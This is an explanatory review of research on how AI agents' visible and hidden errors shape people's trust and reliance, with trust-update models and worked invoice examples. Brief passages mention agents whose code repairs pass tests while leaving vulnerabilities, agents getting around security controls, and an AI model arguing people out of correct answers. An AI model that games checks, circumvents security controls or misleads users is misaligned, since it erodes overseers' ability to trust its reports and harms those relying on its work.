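# How the errors of AI agents shape people's reliance on them

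## Errors, reliance and calibration

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code or sending messages. People rely on an agent when they use it, accept its output or leave its work unchecked. How much they rely on it depends partly on the errors they notice. Those errors are a skewed sample of the ones the agent makes, because some mistakes are easy to notice and others look like correct work.

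An obvious but harmless error can make people rely on an agent too little, while a serious error they don't notice can leave them relying on it too much. Suppose a company's purchasing office uses an agent to process invoices. A buyer sees that it has filed a delivery of printer paper under "livestock". She corrects the entry in a few seconds but goes back to doing her invoices by hand, although the agent had handled about two hundred of them correctly. A bookkeeper in the same office asks the agent for a list of the month's supplier payments and approves it because it is tidy and the totals agree. But the agent took one supplier's bank details from an outdated record, so a large payment goes to an account that the supplier no longer owns. Until the supplier complains, the bookkeeper has good reason to give the agent more work.

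### Trust, misuse and disuse

The standard terms for these two mistakes predate AI agents. They come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who distinguished use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation in general. Use is the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse, which here doesn't imply malice, is relying on a system more than its performance warrants. Disuse is relying on it less than its performance warrants. Designers and managers commit abuse when they automate a function without due regard for the people who will work with it, which can promote both misuse and disuse. Parasuraman and Riley named false alarms as a common cause of disuse. Designers often set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is, so most of the alarms operators hear are false.

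*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives a real case of each mistake. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

Lee and See also separated trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. They defined trust as the expectation that a person or machine will help one reach one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one stands to lose something. In their account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust a system but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22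 experiments on AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that people sometimes distrust a system but have to rely on it anyway. Some misuse and disuse involves no judgement of the system. According to *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002), one cause is that operators do not recognise that they can choose between automated and manual work.

Lee and See used three terms to describe how well trust matches a system's capabilities. Calibration is the match between trust and capability; overtrust leads to misuse and distrust to disuse. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in what the system can do barely changes the person's trust. Specificity is how closely trust follows a particular function or moment instead of the system as a whole. The buyer's trust had low specificity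 because she took an error in labelling invoices, which was evidence about the agent's labelling, as evidence about everything the agent did.

Calibrated reliance, the behavioural counterpart, means relying on the system where it is right and checking or overriding it where it is wrong.

### Measuring calibrated reliance

The simplest measure crosses two facts about each piece of work: whether the output was right, and whether the person accepted it.

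| | Person accepts the output | Person rejects, corrects or redoes it |
|---|---|---|
| Output right | Calibrated | Under-reliance (disuse) |
| Output wrong | Over-reliance (misuse) | Calibrated |

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong outputs that a person accepts, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right outputs that they reject. Suppose an agent gets 90 of 100 invoices right, and a person accepts 81 of those 90 and 6 of the 10 wrong ones. The under-reliance rate is 9 in 90, or 10%, and the over-reliance rate is 6 in 10, or 60%. If the person rejected the other four wrong invoices because they noticed the errors, the detection rate (the share of the agent's errors that the person notices) is 40%, and the undetected error rate (the share of all outputs that are wrong and pass unnoticed) is 6%. Someone who approved everything without looking would have an under-reliance rate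 of 0% and an over-reliance rate of 100%, so neither rate means much without the other.

Ten of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review measure reliance in roughly this way. Another ten also consider the person's answer before seeing the AI's. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for the usual two measures of this second kind, which cover only cases where the person and the AI disagree at first and one of them is right. When the person is wrong at first and the AI is right, relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer. When the person is right at first and the AI is wrong, relative self-reliance is the share in which the person keeps their own answer. Both measures exclude agreement by coincidence, which the table counts as reliance.

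Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to scoring reliance by outcomes. Accepting a recommendation that had a 95% chance of being right is a good decision even if it turns out wrong. Outcome scoring can also give contradictory results. In several published experiments, people with AI advice did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they followed it too little. Yet most of their lost points came from accepting its wrong answers, which looks like following it too much.

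Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree:

γ = Pr(final choice = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's own answer)

They then compare the person's average score, B, with three benchmarks. R is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees both answers and the case itself and always picks the answer with the better prospects. R₀ is the score from always following whichever of the two, person or AI, is better on average. Rᵐ is the best score possible for somebody who follows the AI exactly as often as this person does. The gain available from combining the two is Δ = R − R₀, and the shortfall splits into two parts:

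reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ

With R = 90, R₀ = 80, Rᵐ = 88 and B = 83, the reliance loss is 0.2 and the discrimination loss is 0.5. This person follows the AI about as often as they should but on the wrong occasions, so telling them to trust it more or less would recover little of the loss. The buyer who abandons the agent has only a reliance loss, while a reviewer who queries sound invoices and approves faulty ones has mostly a discrimination loss.

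### Error profiles

An error profile is the distribution of a system's errors by frequency, timing, task, severity and visibility. Two agents can have quite different profiles even if each gets 5 invoices in 100 wrong.

Experimenters can vary most of these dimensions while holding the total fixed. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed people 14 images with a single misclassification, which came first, last or somewhere between, so that only the timing differed and the classifier's accuracy stayed the same. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. One, three or five of the attempts failed, and the failures were either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.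 Difficulty here means difficulty for a human. AI systems fail at some tasks that people find easy and succeed at some that people find hard, a pattern researchers call a jagged frontier. A person therefore cannot safely infer from an agent's success on a hard task that it will manage an easy one.

Severity is the harm an error does, and reversibility is whether anybody can undo it. Severe errors are often hard to reverse, but not always. A payment to the wrong account is severe but may be recoverable, while an email to the wrong colleague is usually trivial but impossible to unsend. Severity also depends on who judges it, so Freel and colleagues had 117 people rate candidate images before classifying any mistake as serious.

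A false alarm is a warning about something harmless, such as when an agent stops work to flag a legitimate invoice as suspected fraud. A miss is a failure to flag something harmful, such as when an agent pays a fraudulent invoice. Freel and colleagues restricted their experiment to false alarms because people respond differently to the two. The person overseeing an agent sees nearly all of its false alarms, because they interrupt the work, but learns of a miss only if somebody discovers it later.

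How visible an error is matters most for the discussion that follows. A failed test or an absurd output is easy to notice, but a silent defect looks like success unless somebody checks closely. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that in 1,030 runs in which agents repaired insecure code, there were 170 confirmed cases where the repair passed its tests but left the code vulnerable.

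An agent's expressed confidence can make its errors harder to notice. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one AI explanation of a moral judgement about an image and a short scenario, varying both the explanation's tone and the flaws in its reasoning. Readers were less likely to spot an error when the explanation used phrases such as "without doubt", but their agreement with the verdict and their reported trust stayed about the same.

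### Noticing an error and updating on it

An error affects reliance in two stages. The person must first notice it, and then it must change what the person believes and does. As a rough approximation,

expected change in reliance = probability of noticing × size of the change once noticed

A salient error draws attention and weighs heavily in a person's judgement, so it can score high on both factors, as the livestock invoice did. A silent defect fails on the first factor because people don't see it, so its severity has no effect on their reliance.

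The first factor alone can distort a person's picture of an agent. Suppose an agent makes ten errors. Two are visible failures, which the user always catches, and eight are silent defects, which the user catches one time in ten. On average, the user sees 2.8 errors. Visible failures are 20% of the errors the agent made but 71% of those the user saw. The user therefore underestimates how often the agent errs and overestimates how many of its errors are obvious.

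Park and colleagues' results fit this account. When an explanation contradicted itself, 69% of readers said it contained an error, compared with 66% when it invented details and 39% when it skipped a necessary step. About 16% said the same of sound explanations, so some of these reports were guesses. On a seven-point scale, trust was 0.9 points lower after a contradiction than after a sound explanation, 1.0 points lower after invented details, and less than 0.4 points lower after a skipped step. Each participant saw only one explanation, so the experiment doesn't show how people revise their opinions over weeks of use.

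People who notice an AI agent's errors do not always adjust how much they rely on it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which students answered questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a language model. In one version, the model argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations; in another, it argued for the right one. In the fifth, it tried to talk participants out of a correct answer that they felt sure of. Among participants who learned the true answer after every conversation, the model succeeded 21% of the time if it had previously argued for wrong answers and 67% if it had argued for right ones. Without that feedback, the rates were 48% and 38%, a difference that could be due to chance.

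The students without feedback showed some awareness of the model's errors. In an earlier experiment in the series, those whose model had been wrong every time rated it as incorrect more often than those whose model had been right (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). Yet they followed it about as often on questions they had been unsure about (89% of the time against 90%). Jones and colleagues suggest that the students had a latent awareness of the errors that was too weak to change their behaviour, though they allow that the students' own record of following the model may have shaped the ratings. Reliance also began high, before the model had built a good record, and fell only with evidence of inaccuracy, so undetected errors are more dangerous than they would be for a wary user.

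People can also update too far, as in algorithm aversion, the tendency to drop an algorithm after seeing it err even when it does better than the alternative. Others may keep using the system but check it more. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One had been accepting output without much thought until the AI cited an article that did not exist. The interviewee said this "snapped me out of it" and was a reminder to verify things. That person kept using AI and checked it more, which is closer to calibrated reliance than the buyer's response. Whether the extra checking lasted is unknown.

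### From advice to action

Most of the measures above come from research on advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) distinguishes between consulting an AI, letting it draft a message for review, and letting it act on a person's behalf. The closer a person comes to letting the AI act, the less we can learn about their reliance from experiments on consultation.

Agents take many steps, so small error rates add up. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, and errors are independent and never corrected, an agent will finish a 50-step task without an error only about 61% of the time. A person who approves the result approves all 50 steps at once. Agents do not reliably correct their own errors. *FeatureArc* (2026) tested coding agents that build software in stages. In 94.9% of cases, the agents carried on from a failed stage without detecting the earlier error. By the time a person sees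 something wrong, its cause may lie several stages back. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the steps also come too fast and in too great a volume for meaningful review.

Jones and colleagues note that real feedback on AI advice is often delayed, absent or hard to attribute, since a failed business decision has many possible causes. The same is true of work delegated to an agent. By the time the supplier complains, the bookkeeper may have approved two more months of payments, and he may well blame the supplier's records.

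Some agent actions are irreversible. Mitchell and colleagues list deleting files, making unauthorised transactions and publishing private data. Rejecting a bad draft prevents the harm, but objecting to a completed transfer does not, even though the table would count both responses as calibrated. People have to judge irreversible actions before the agent takes them, which is why many agents stop to ask permission. Frequent requests lead to what Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue, where users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

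People who delegate a task have typically not done it themselves, so they have no answer of their own to compare with the AI's, whereas people who ask for advice usually have one. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Without that answer, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance cannot be computed, and the person reviewing the work has to find the error in the work itself. Several of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees checked only the visible result, and one said that they seldom looked at what a coding agent was doing unless it was not working.

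## Models of how trust changes after success and failure

Several research groups have modelled mathematically how trust rises after a success and falls after a failure. They fitted the models to data from people who worked with simulated pumps, drones, robots or recognition aids for dozens of trials. Most of this work predates AI agents, and in nearly all of it people learned immediately whether the machine had been right. The models therefore describe how much trust changes after a person notices an error, but not how likely the person is to notice it.

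The models differ most in how they treat past outcomes. In some, the effect of an error fades with each new trial. In another, every error counts permanently, and later successes only reduce its relative weight.

### A fading memory of faults

Lee and Moray published the best-known early model in 1992, based on an experiment with a simulated plant that pasteurised orange juice. Participants ran two pumps and a heater, and could control each by hand or leave it on automatic. According to Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, each person completed 60 trials over three days, ten of them for training, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after every trial. A pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault.

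Lee and Moray treated the ratings as a time series. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, write the model as:

T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t)

Here T(t) is trust after trial t, P(t) is the plant's performance on that trial (output divided by input), and F(t) is the fault, if there was one. A₁ is the weight of performance and A₂ is the weight of faults, which is negative because faults lower trust. φ₁ is the fraction of the previous trial's trust that carries over. φ₂ and φ₃ set how much the previous trial's performance and faults still affect trust, and a(t) is random variation.

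The carry-over term makes a fault's effect on trust fade. If φ₁ is 0.6, φ₃ is zero and a fault lowers trust by 3 points, trust is 1.8 points lower than it would otherwise have been after one more trial, 1.1 points lower after two, and about 0.02 points lower after ten.

Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found the same gradual pattern, with the effects of faults spread over several trials. In a further experiment, Lee combined operators' trust with their self-confidence in running the plant by hand. A time-series model that used both, along with each person's general bias for or against automation, accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much people used the three automatic controllers. Another experiment with different faults gave the same result. These percentages measure how closely the model fitted the data, which is an easier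 test than predicting the behaviour of new people.

The equation is linear, so a fault lowers trust by the same amount whether trust is at 3 or 9, and the predicted rating can fall outside the scale. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues add that nothing in the model justifies treating trust as a weighted sum of these quantities. The model also needs numerical measures of performance and faults, which are available in a pasteurisation plant but not in many other kinds of work.

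### From trust to reliance

A person may not change what they do when their trust falls. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, proposed that people compare their trust in the automation with their self-confidence and change what they do only when the difference is large enough. Their model builds on decision field theory, in which a preference builds up during deliberation until it crosses a threshold. It also links each decision to the next, because what an operator chooses now affects what they can observe later.

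The operator begins with a belief about how capable the automation is. While its performance is in view, the belief moves towards the truth:

B(n) = B(n−1) + (1/b₁)[C(n−1) − B(n−1)]

B(n) is the belief at step n, C is the automation's true capability and b₁ measures how opaque the interface is. When b₁ is 1, the operator sees the capability perfectly; at 100, they can barely sense a gradual change. While the performance is out of view, the belief drifts back towards its starting value B₀ instead:

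B(n) = B(n−1) + (1/b₀)[B₀ − B(n−1)]

A larger b₀ makes this drift slower. The same pair of equations governs the operator's belief about their own manual skill. Trust, T, and self-confidence, SC, then follow the two beliefs with a delay:

T(n) = (1 − s)T(n−1) + sB_A(n) + ε(n)

SC(n) = (1 − s)SC(n−1) + sB_M(n) + ε(n)

B_A is the belief about the automation, B_M is the belief about manual control, and ε is random variation. The parameter s, between 0 and 1, sets the inertia of trust and self-confidence, which respond more slowly to new evidence when s is smaller. The operator's preference for automation is trust minus self-confidence, T(n) − SC(n). With a threshold of θ, an operator using the automation switches to manual control when this preference falls below −θ, and an operator working by hand switches back when it rises above θ.

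The threshold makes people stick with what they are doing. Suppose an operator's self-confidence stays at 0.6 and the threshold is 0.27, a value that Gao and Lee used. If the automation is on, the operator keeps it on until trust drops below 0.33. Once it is off, the operator doesn't turn it back on until trust rises above 0.87. Between those levels, one person may be using the automation while another who trusts it equally is not, because of what happened earlier. A trivial error can also make someone stop using a system if earlier errors have brought them close to the threshold.

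Gao and Lee compared the model with data from 24 people who ran a later version of the pasteurisation plant, in which either the automatic or the manual controls developed faults that grew over ten trials. The model explained 74% to 79% of the variation in reliance across four conditions. However, Gao and Lee chose some of the parameter values to fit the same data, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well the model would predict other people's reliance.

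Their checks on single parameters are more informative. They show that, in this experiment at least, sudden switching between automatic and manual control mattered far more than gradual changes in trust. In the condition with the 79% fit, removing the threshold cut the fit to 6%, because the simulated operators then switched back and forth within a trial. Within nearly every trial, real participants used only one mode. Removing the inertia in trust and self-confidence lowered the fit only to 77%, although the simulated operators' beliefs still lagged behind events.

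### Counting successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, model trust as a weighted tally. They describe a person's trust at any moment by a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. The predicted trust is its mean:

T = α / (α + β)

A success adds wˢ to α, and a failure adds wᶠ to β. These weights and the starting values of α and β differ from person to person. Somebody who starts with α and β both at 2 has a trust of 0.50, the same as somebody who starts with both at 50, but needs far less evidence to change their mind.

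If D stands for α + β, the effect of a single event is:

rise after a success = wˢβ / [D(D + wˢ)]

fall after a failure = wᶠα / [D(D + wᶠ)]

D grows with every interaction, so each new event moves trust less than the last one of its kind, and trust settles down. The fall also depends on α, which is large when trust is high. Someone who trusts a system a great deal therefore has more to lose from a failure than to gain from one more success. If the system's reliability, r, stays constant, trust eventually approaches:

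rwˢ / [rwˢ + (1 − r)wᶠ]

A person who gives successes and failures equal weight ends up with trust equal to the system's reliability. If failures weigh three times as much as successes, trust in a system that is right 90% of the time settles at 0.75. That is too low as an estimate of reliability, but a person who loses more from a failure than they gain from a success may have good reason to be cautious.

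Guo and Yang tested their model on data from an experiment in which 39 participants steered four simulated drones while checking the drones' images for threats, over 100 trials. The drones' threat alerts were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. Guo and Yang left out one participant at a time, estimated typical parameter values from the other 38 and used them to predict the left-out participant's trust ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.072, compared with 0.101 for a model of Lee and Moray's kind and 0.139 for Optimo, a probabilistic model that treats trust as a hidden variable. However, Guo and Yang had simplified both of those models to use only the drones' record.

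The model's predictions relied on each new person's first ten trust ratings and then one rating in every ten. When the model received only one in 25, the error rose to 0.085. It also fit some people much better than others. Guo and Yang found one group whose trust changed as the model predicts, a second whose ratings fluctuated widely, and a third whose trust stayed low regardless of how the drones performed.

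The model assumes that the system's ability never changes, that every outcome is a clear success or failure, and that the person learns of it immediately. An AI agent can violate all three assumptions. Its developer may replace the underlying AI model, its work may be partly right, and a defect that goes unnoticed counts as a success.

### How much more a failure counts

Yang and colleagues directly measured the effect of single successes and failures on trust. Their 75 participants each viewed 150 pictures for two seconds at a time and then did 40 recognition trials. In each trial, participants picked which of two images they had seen before, read an automated aid's recommendation, made a final choice and learned whether that choice was right. They then rated their trust in the aid, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the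 time, depending on the group. Participants knew that it was imperfect but not how often it erred.

| Person's first answer | Aid's advice | Person's final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

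Failures changed trust about three times as much as successes did. This difference appeared in both comparisons where the person's own answers were the same and only the aid's advice differed. Earlier experiments had found it with one or two failures in a long run of successes, where a failure might stand out only because it was rare. Here it persisted even though people in the 70% group saw 12 failures in 40 trials.

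The aid's errors reduced trust more when they led to a wrong final answer than when people caught them. When people knew the answer and the aid contradicted them, trust fell by 5.0 points if they gave in and got it wrong, but by 3.7 if they held to their own answer. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how things turned out. But the larger drop may have been reasonable, since the people who gave in had lost a correct answer because of the aid, while those who held firm had lost nothing. There was no matching effect for correct advice, where the difference between 1.9 and 1.6 could be due to chance.

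The change in trust also depended on the person's own ability. Correct advice raised trust more when the person had been wrong at first than when they had been right. Wrong advice seemed to lower trust more when the person had been right at first (5.0 points) than when they had been wrong (4.2 points), but the evidence for this difference is weaker.

The aid's overall reliability had no detectable effect on how much trust changed after each success or failure, but it had a large effect on final trust, which was 56.6 in the 70% group, 73.8 in the 80% group and 81.6 in the 90% group. Yang and colleagues conclude that reliability affects trust through the number of failures people experience. If each success added 1.5 points and each failure removed 4.3, trust would fall by about 10 points in the 70% group, which saw 28 successes and 12 failures, and rise by about 37 in the 90% group, which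 saw 36 successes and 4 failures. The actual gap between those two groups was 25 points rather than 47, as one would expect if gains shrink when trust is already high.

*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) also separates the effect of one event from the accumulated effect. Each simulated failure had 1.5 times the impact of a success, but total losses of trust came to only 13% of total gains when the robot was 90% reliable, and 53% when it was 30% reliable. The paper attributes this to failures being scarce, but that cannot be the full explanation, because a robot that is 30% reliable fails more than twice as often as it succeeds.

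Trust can fall more after a failure than it rises after a success even if people don't overreact to failure. In the Beta model, someone who gives both events equal weight and has a trust of 0.70 after many trials will lose about 2.3 times as much trust after a failure as they gain after a success, because trust has more room to fall than to rise. Yang and colleagues' matched comparisons gave ratios of about 2.6 and 3.1, so much of the asymmetry may come from trust already being fairly high. Guo and Yang's estimates are better evidence that people give failures more weight, since their model accounts for the current level of trust. For most of the 39 participants, wᶠ was larger than wˢ.

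Nor is the difference universal. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, used a running-average model, which psychologists know as the Rescorla–Wagner rule. In its simplest form it is:

T(t+1) = T(t) + λ[g(t) − T(t)]

The outcome g(t) is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. After each outcome, the person's expectation moves toward it by a fraction λ, the learning rate, of the gap between them. Separate learning rates for successes and failures allow people to react more strongly to one than to the other. Li and Steyvers applied this rule to both a person's baseline trust in an AI and how much the person took account of the AI's stated confidence.

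In Li and Steyvers's study, 200 participants completed 50 trials in which an AI stated which colour of dots was more numerous and how confident it was, and participants judged whether it was right. The AI was right only half the time, and in some groups its stated confidence was systematically too high or too low. When the AI was overconfident, baseline trust changed more after errors than after successes, with learning rates of 0.46 and 0.29. In another group, it changed more after successes. Li and Steyvers argue that people learn most from the outcomes that are most informative about the AI. Their model matched 75% of participants' judgements, but they tested it on the same data they used to fit it.

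### Differences between tasks and people

The models so far treat all failures alike. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, used a linear-Gaussian model, in which the next level of trust is a straight-line function of the current level plus normally distributed noise:

T(t+1) ~ N(a_e T(t) + c_e, σ_e)

N is the normal distribution, given by its mean and then its standard deviation, σ_e. The subscript e stands for the event, so the slope a_e, the intercept c_e and the noise can all differ between, say, a success with a bottle and a failure with a wine glass. Chen and colleagues estimated these values from 222 people who watched videos of a robot clearing a table and could step in before it touched each object. The higher a person's trust, the more trust they lost after a failure, as in the Beta model.

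Including people's trust only slightly improved predictions of whether they would intervene. The model that included trust had a log-likelihood of −153.37, compared with −156.40 for the one that ignored it (closer to zero is better). Both figures were calculated on the data used to fit the models. The risk of the task already explained much of when people intervened, since they did so most often to protect the glass.

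*Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) uses a Markov model in which trust is either high or low. The probability of switching between the two depends only on the current level of trust and the latest event. These probabilities were inferred from the interventions of 33 people supervising a robot that collected objects from shelves. Failure on an easy task turned high trust into low trust with a probability of 0.71, compared with 0.33 for failure on a hard task. Success on a hard task turned low trust back into high trust with a probability of 0.64, while success on an easy task did not restore it. The figure for easy failures is uncertain because each participant saw only about one.

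Mangalindan and colleagues then tested the model in practice with 18 new people. A robot that used it to decide when to ask for help earned a median score of 84, against 69 for a robot that ignored trust. This suggests that the model captures something useful about new users, but the scores don't directly measure how accurately it predicts their trust.

Trust also changes differently from person to person. *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (Liu, Akash and colleagues, 2021) analysed 138 people who watched a simulated automated car pass through ten intersections and could press a key to take over. The car braked late and hard at some of the intersections. About a quarter of the participants formed a "skeptical" group, who began with less trust and lost it faster when the car drove badly. Modelling the skeptical and confident groups separately reduced the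 average squared error in predicting trust for held-out participants by 31%. This probably overstates the benefit, because Liu and colleagues sorted people into groups using ratings from the whole drive, including those the models then had to predict.

Predicting what people did was harder. Liu and colleagues scored predictions of take-overs with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed take-overs and false predictions. A single model for everybody scored 0.42, while the separate models scored 0.47 for the confident group and 0.65 for the skeptical group. None of the models here has been shown to predict accurately when a new user will stop relying on a system, and for oversight that moment matters more than how the user rates the system.

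### One failure in 20 interactions

The tally and the running average differ in when an error damages trust most. Suppose a person has 20 interactions with an agent and notices every outcome, and the agent fails only once, on either the first or the last interaction. Both models count failures three times as much as successes. In the tally (the Beta model), α and β both start at 2, and successes have a weight of 1 and failures a weight of 3. In the running average, trust starts at 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.1 for successes and 0.3 for failures.

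| Model | Failure first: immediate fall | Failure first: trust after 20 | Failure last: immediate fall | Failure last: trust after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta model | 0.50 to 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.91 to 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Running average | 0.50 to 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.93 to 0.65 | 0.65 |

In the Beta model, a failure at the start raises β from 2 to 5, which gives a trust of 2/7, or 0.29. The 19 successes that follow raise α from 2 to 21, and trust ends at 21/26, or 0.81. If the successes come first, trust rises to 21/23, or 0.91, before the failure lowers it to the same 21/26. The order doesn't affect the final figure because the model only adds up successes and failures. It does affect trust along the way, which after ten interactions is 0.69 if the failure came first and 0.86 if it is still to come.

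In the running average, a failure removes 30% of the person's current trust. An early failure lowers trust from 0.50 to 0.35. Each success then closes a tenth of the remaining distance to 1, so after 19 successes trust is 1 − 0.65 × 0.9¹⁹, or 0.91. If all 20 attempts had succeeded, trust would be 0.94. If the failure comes after the 19 successes instead, trust falls from 0.93 to 0.65, and the agent needs another 16 successes in a row to restore it.

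The gap between the models widens as the record gets longer. With the same settings, the trust of the buyer who gave up on the invoice agent after about two hundred correct invoices and one absurd label falls from 0.99 to 0.98 in the Beta model and from 1.00 to 0.70 in the running average. Updating a long tally would hardly lead her to give up. Her reaction is easier to understand if recent events dominate her judgement, or if she took the error as a sign of a problem worse than one mistake in two hundred.

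Neither model alone predicts that early errors damage trust more in the long run than late ones. In the Beta model, an early failure ultimately counts the same as a late one, and in the running average it counts much less. Lee and Moray's equation resembles the running average because the effect of an old fault fades from trial to trial. If experiments on timing find lasting harm from early errors, the cause must be something these updating rules leave out.

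Gao and Lee's threshold is one possible explanation for why an early failure can have a lasting effect. A person with a self-confidence of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.27 switches to manual work once trust drops below 0.33. In the Beta example, an early failure lowers trust to 0.29, which is enough to cause the switch, while a late one leaves it at 0.81. A person who stops using the agent after the early failure also stops learning about it, so the 19 successes that would have restored their trust never happen.

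## Models of errors that users do not see

The models in the previous section apply once a person has noticed an error. To include the errors that nobody notices, let e be the agent's error rate and d the user's detection rate. For each action:

rate of errors seen = e × d

rate of errors missed = e × (1 − d)

Suppose a user reviews 10,000 actions by each of two agents.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
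| Error rate | 4% | 1% |
| Detection rate | 90% | 20% |
| Errors made | 400 | 100 |
| Errors seen | 360 | 20 |
| Errors missed | 40 | 80 |

Users catch 18 times as many errors from agent A as from agent B, so B looks more reliable, but they miss twice as many from B. B still makes fewer errors in total, so A isn't always the better choice. If reviewing takes the same effort for both, B does more harm overall when a missed error is more than 8.5 times as harmful as a caught one. The ratio is easily that high when a caught error takes seconds to correct and a missed one sends a payment to the wrong account.

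Users respond to the errors they see. In Anthis and colleagues' experiment, the average amount people would pay to use the AI tool fell from 27 to 21 cents as visible failures rose from one in ten to five in ten. But users can't work out the agent's error rate, e, from the errors they see unless they also know d, the share of errors they catch. Twenty visible errors in 10,000 actions could mean that the agent made 20 errors and the user caught them all, or that it made 2,000 and the user caught 1%. In the Beta model, someone who counts every unnoticed error as a success and gives failures three times the weight of successes will end up with a trust of about 0.90 in A and 0.99 in B.

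Detection rates probably also differ between trivial and serious errors. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, asked 73 experienced users of AI agents to rate scenarios covering 23 kinds of failure. Participants generally thought that the most severe kinds, such as getting around security controls, were the hardest to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). These ratings are expectations, not measured detection rates. If they are right, though, a user can catch most of an agent's errors and still miss most of the harm. For example, someone who catches nine errors that each do 5 units of damage, but misses one that does 5,000, has caught 90% of the errors but less than 1% of the damage.

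### Early failures and the hot stove effect

In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) used the term "hot stove effect" for the bias that arises when people stop learning about options they have given up. People who overestimate an option keep trying it and find out that they were wrong, while those who underestimate it stop trying it and never find out.

Because of this effect, an early failure can make a person stop using the agent permanently. Suppose the Beta model keeps its earlier settings but a person also quits for good once trust falls below 0.4. A failure on the first interaction then makes the person quit, and so does a first failure on the second, which lowers trust to 0.38. If the first failure comes on the third interaction, trust falls only to 0.44 and the person keeps using the agent.

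If q is the rate of errors the user notices, and q is below a third, the share of users who eventually quit under these settings is:

share who quit = 2q / (1 − q)

With a noticed error rate of 10%, about 22% of users quit, and 19% do so within the first two interactions. If they had stayed, their trust would have settled at around 0.75. Agent A would lose 7.5% of its users and agent B only 0.4%, even though B lets through more errors.

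People with firmer initial opinions are less likely to give up on an agent after an early failure. Someone who starts with α and β both at 10 has a trust of 0.43 after an immediate failure and keeps using the agent. Denrell and March found that slower adaptation generally protects against giving up too early, but also makes people persist longer with options that really are poor.

The bias can arise even if people only sample an option less after bad results, without quitting entirely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) considers a learner who samples an option twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. If the option's payoffs have a true average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the learner's expected final average is −0.141, and the final average is negative 59% of the time. A bad start affects the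 final average more because fewer samples follow it. An initial average of −1 becomes −0.67 in expectation after one more sample, while an initial average of +1 shrinks to 0.17 after ten more. Ideal Bayesian learners have no such bias on average, but when payoffs and prior beliefs are both normally distributed, most of them still underestimate the option.

The bias changes sign if people gather less evidence after a good start. Swapping the two sample sizes in Denrell's example gives an expected final average of +0.141. Denrell does not discuss AI, but by the same reasoning, users who check an agent less as they come to trust it would tend to overtrust it. Using an agent less after a bad start tends to produce undertrust.

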